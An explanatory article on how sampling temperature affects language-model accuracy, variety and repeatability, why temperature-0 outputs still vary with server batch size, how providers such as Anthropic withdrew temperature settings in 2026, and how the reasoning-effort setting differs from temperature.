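A language model can write something false because sampling picked a less probable token, or because the false answer was the most probable one. Lowering the temperature makes the first kind of error less common and the second kind more common. Suppose a test has four questions with two possible answers each, and the model gives the correct answers the probabilities in the second column.

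| Question | Correct at temperature 1 | Correct at temperature 0.5 | Correct under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The expected score is the same in every column. Under greedy decoding the model gives the same two wrong answers every time, while at temperature 1 it sometimes gets those questions right and sometimes misses the other two. Lowering the temperature would raise the expected score if the model's first choices were mostly right and reduce it if they were mostly wrong.

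Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, measured accuracy on 240 problems with definite answers. Half required finding the value of a variable after a series of assignments, and half required arithmetic with several operations. Grover prompted the models to write only the final number. Each model answered every problem once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 9,360 answers.

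| Model | Greedy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B, a base model | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, instruction-tuned | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

Temperature made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned models. Qwen wrote only a number every time, as instructed, and about 88% of those numbers were wrong with or without sampling.

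Grover attributes the stability to instruction tuning. That fits the evidence that later training concentrates a model's probabilities, but the comparison includes only one base model, which also differs from the others in size and training data. The base model's decline is only about five problems out of 240. Temperature also had little chance to affect the results, because each answer was a single number and required very few draws. A long chain of thought requires thousands, and at a high temperature some are likely to fall on positions like the price of the cleats. All three models are small and weak by current standards.

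A temperature of zero also hides the model's uncertainty, which is a disadvantage for someone worried about falsehoods. The user sees the same answer every time, whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. Asking several times at temperature 1 shows how often the model gives each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models gave short answers, this share was a good guide to how often the answer was right. At temperature 0.5, the share would overstate the model's confidence. In the table, an answer with a probability of 60% would appear 69% of the time.

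### Temperature as a creativity setting

A higher temperature makes responses differ more from each other. People want that variety from a creative model, but they also want ideas that fit the request, and a higher temperature raises the probability of every low-ranked token, whether or not it fits.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, describe early work on recurrent networks, an older design for language models, in which low temperatures could produce repetitive text and high ones incoherent text. The output most resembled natural language somewhere in between. Later studies of GPT-2 and Pythia, two early families of base models, reported signs of a sharp transition at a particular temperature, similar to a magnet losing its magnetism when heated past a certain point. One of these studies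 put the transition in GPT-2 near a temperature of 0.1.

If such a transition were general, text with realistic long-range structure might appear only near one particular temperature. Kühn and Rosenow tested this on an invented language. One symbol at the top of a tree produces two, each of those produces two more, and after ten levels the text has 1,024 symbols. Because the rules are known, a program can calculate the exact next-symbol probabilities and then apply a temperature to them, so errors in a trained network could not affect the result.

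Temperature changed how much one symbol revealed about another and how fast this fell with distance. But the decline followed a power law at every temperature tested, and the study found no sharp transition. Long-range structure in this language therefore did not depend on a special temperature. Trained models may behave differently, since they also make errors that can build up as they generate text.

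Troshin and colleagues generated 25 responses to each problem and measured variety by counting the different word sequences among the correct ones, so that mistakes would not count as variety. As the temperature rose, variety increased and accuracy fell. The usual ways of excluding unlikely tokens, including top-k, top-p and min-p, mostly gave the same trade-off, and none was clearly better than the others. The measure still counts differences in wording, so a response that restates the same solution in new words scores as well as one with a new idea.

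Temperature is more accurately called a variety setting than a creativity setting. When many answers are acceptable, as in a list of shop names, more variety may be all the user needs. In a story or a proof, a useful new idea usually takes many tokens that work together, and choosing each token more randomly is an unreliable way to get one.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

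Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same response. Users of online models often get different responses anyway, because of how computers add numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it stores most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example in which eight numbers have 102 different sums depending on the order.

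The company found that when a language model generates text, the order of addition does not usually depend on which of the GPU's many parallel cores finishes first, contrary to a common explanation for why results vary. When a program multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it gets exactly the same result each time.

The number of requests that a server processes together, called the batch size, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control. In a large batch, each core can compute its own sums from start to finish, but in a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and adds their partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The same problem can arise on other types of processor.

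Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal note that in some services, the choice of sub-networks can depend on the other requests in the batch.

The differences are tiny and usually do not change which token is most likely, but they can when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the response can be completely different.

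Thinking Machines measured how much responses vary at temperature 0 using Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It requested 1,000 responses to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different ones. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the same mechanism could also change a number in a calculation.

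The company then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, standard software might divide 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces under a different load. The new kernels fix the size of the pieces instead. If the size is 256, for example, 1,000 entries are always divided into three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

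This makes generation slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved version. The company had put little work into making the kernels faster.

Rounding also matters during RL. The software that generates the rollouts and the software that updates the weights usually do their arithmetic differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The model therefore learns from text produced by a slightly different policy than the one being updated. In one RLVR experiment on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with a mathematical correction, or when both programs computed exactly the same probabilities.

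Randomness and repeatability are separate. In a demonstration by Hydari and Iqbal, two copies of GPT-2 sample at temperature 0.8 but should still write the same text, because they run on an ordinary processor and start from the same random seed. An online service at temperature 0 may return different texts for the same prompt, even though it draws nothing at random. Using the same seed and exact arithmetic is still not enough to repeat an agent's run, because the web pages and databases it uses may change between runs. Developers also have to save what the tools returned and play it back.

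### How providers withdrew the settings

Many developers can no longer set the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models accept only the default value. Google first warned that values below 1.0 could make its models get stuck in loops, and its later Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) ignores the setting.

A low temperature can cause loops. Suppose a model has begun to repeat a paragraph, and at the end of each repetition it assigns a 90% probability to starting the paragraph again and 10% to moving on. At temperature 1, the model moves on after about ten repetitions on average. At temperature 0.5, the chance of moving on falls to 1.2%, so it takes about 82 repetitions on average, and with greedy decoding it never moves on. In a real model the probabilities would change as the text grew, but repetition often makes further repetition more likely. Long chains of thought give a model many opportunities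 to enter a loop.

Anthropic removed the settings in stages. In 2025 Anthropic allowed developers to set temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the later steps:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 launches; it returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| May and June | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 launch with the same rule |
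| August | The company's Python software drops the three settings |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 launches; requests that set any of the three can fail |

According to Anthropic, a new version of the programming interface, dated October 21, 2026, returns an error on every model when a request includes any of the three settings. Anthropic tells developers to leave them out for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

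Other companies that pass requests on to Claude can handle this differently. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the three settings as ignored for that model, so a program that still sends a temperature would keep working, but the temperature would have no effect. A developer who does not read the guide could easily mistake chance differences in the output for effects of the setting.

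A likely reason for the withdrawal is that RL trains a model on text sampled with particular settings. The reward measures how well the model does with those settings, so developers have less evidence about how it behaves with others. Another reason may be watermarking, which hides a pattern in text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anthropic notes that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that still accepts the settings in some requests, might not carry the watermark if a developer has changed them. This suggests that the watermark depends on how the program samples tokens.

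The rules apply only to models that a company runs on its own servers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still choose any temperature, because their own program does the sampling.

### Reasoning effort

Effort, the setting that developers of Claude models now use most, influences how much work the model does on a request. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level affects every token the model writes, including its reasoning, tool calls and reply, although on some models it hardly changes the length of the reply. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

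Effort and temperature act at different points. Temperature rescales the probabilities after the model has computed them. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", which implies that the model responds to the effort level as it would to an instruction in the prompt. Presumably it learned to do this in training.

Temperature and effort level have different effects on when a model stops thinking. Suppose that after 500 tokens of reasoning, the model assigns 80% probability to continuing and 20% to starting its answer. A temperature of 0.5 would change these to 94% and 6%, and no temperature could make stopping the more likely choice. A lower effort level could, because it can change the probabilities the model computes before temperature is applied. On a hard enough problem, the model still thinks at low effort, but less than at a higher level.

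Effort can therefore affect accuracy in a way that temperature cannot. More reasoning lets a model work out intermediate results and check them, whereas temperature only changes how the program chooses among the tokens the model has already ranked. In long agent tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early when effort is set to low.

More effort does not always help. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at high, which already provides most of the gain in capability, and says that max often adds only a little over xhigh. High effort also produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5, so Anthropic recommends retesting the levels for each new model.

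Effort also affects cost and waiting time, since users pay for reasoning tokens even when they cannot read them. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, and in *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic tells those who used to do so to lower the effort instead. Claude app users can choose an effort level from a menu, and Anthropic warns that higher levels use up their allowance faster.

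A low effort setting makes the model write fewer tokens. It doesn't replace a low temperature, because the program still draws each token at random, so two runs at the same effort level can give different answers.
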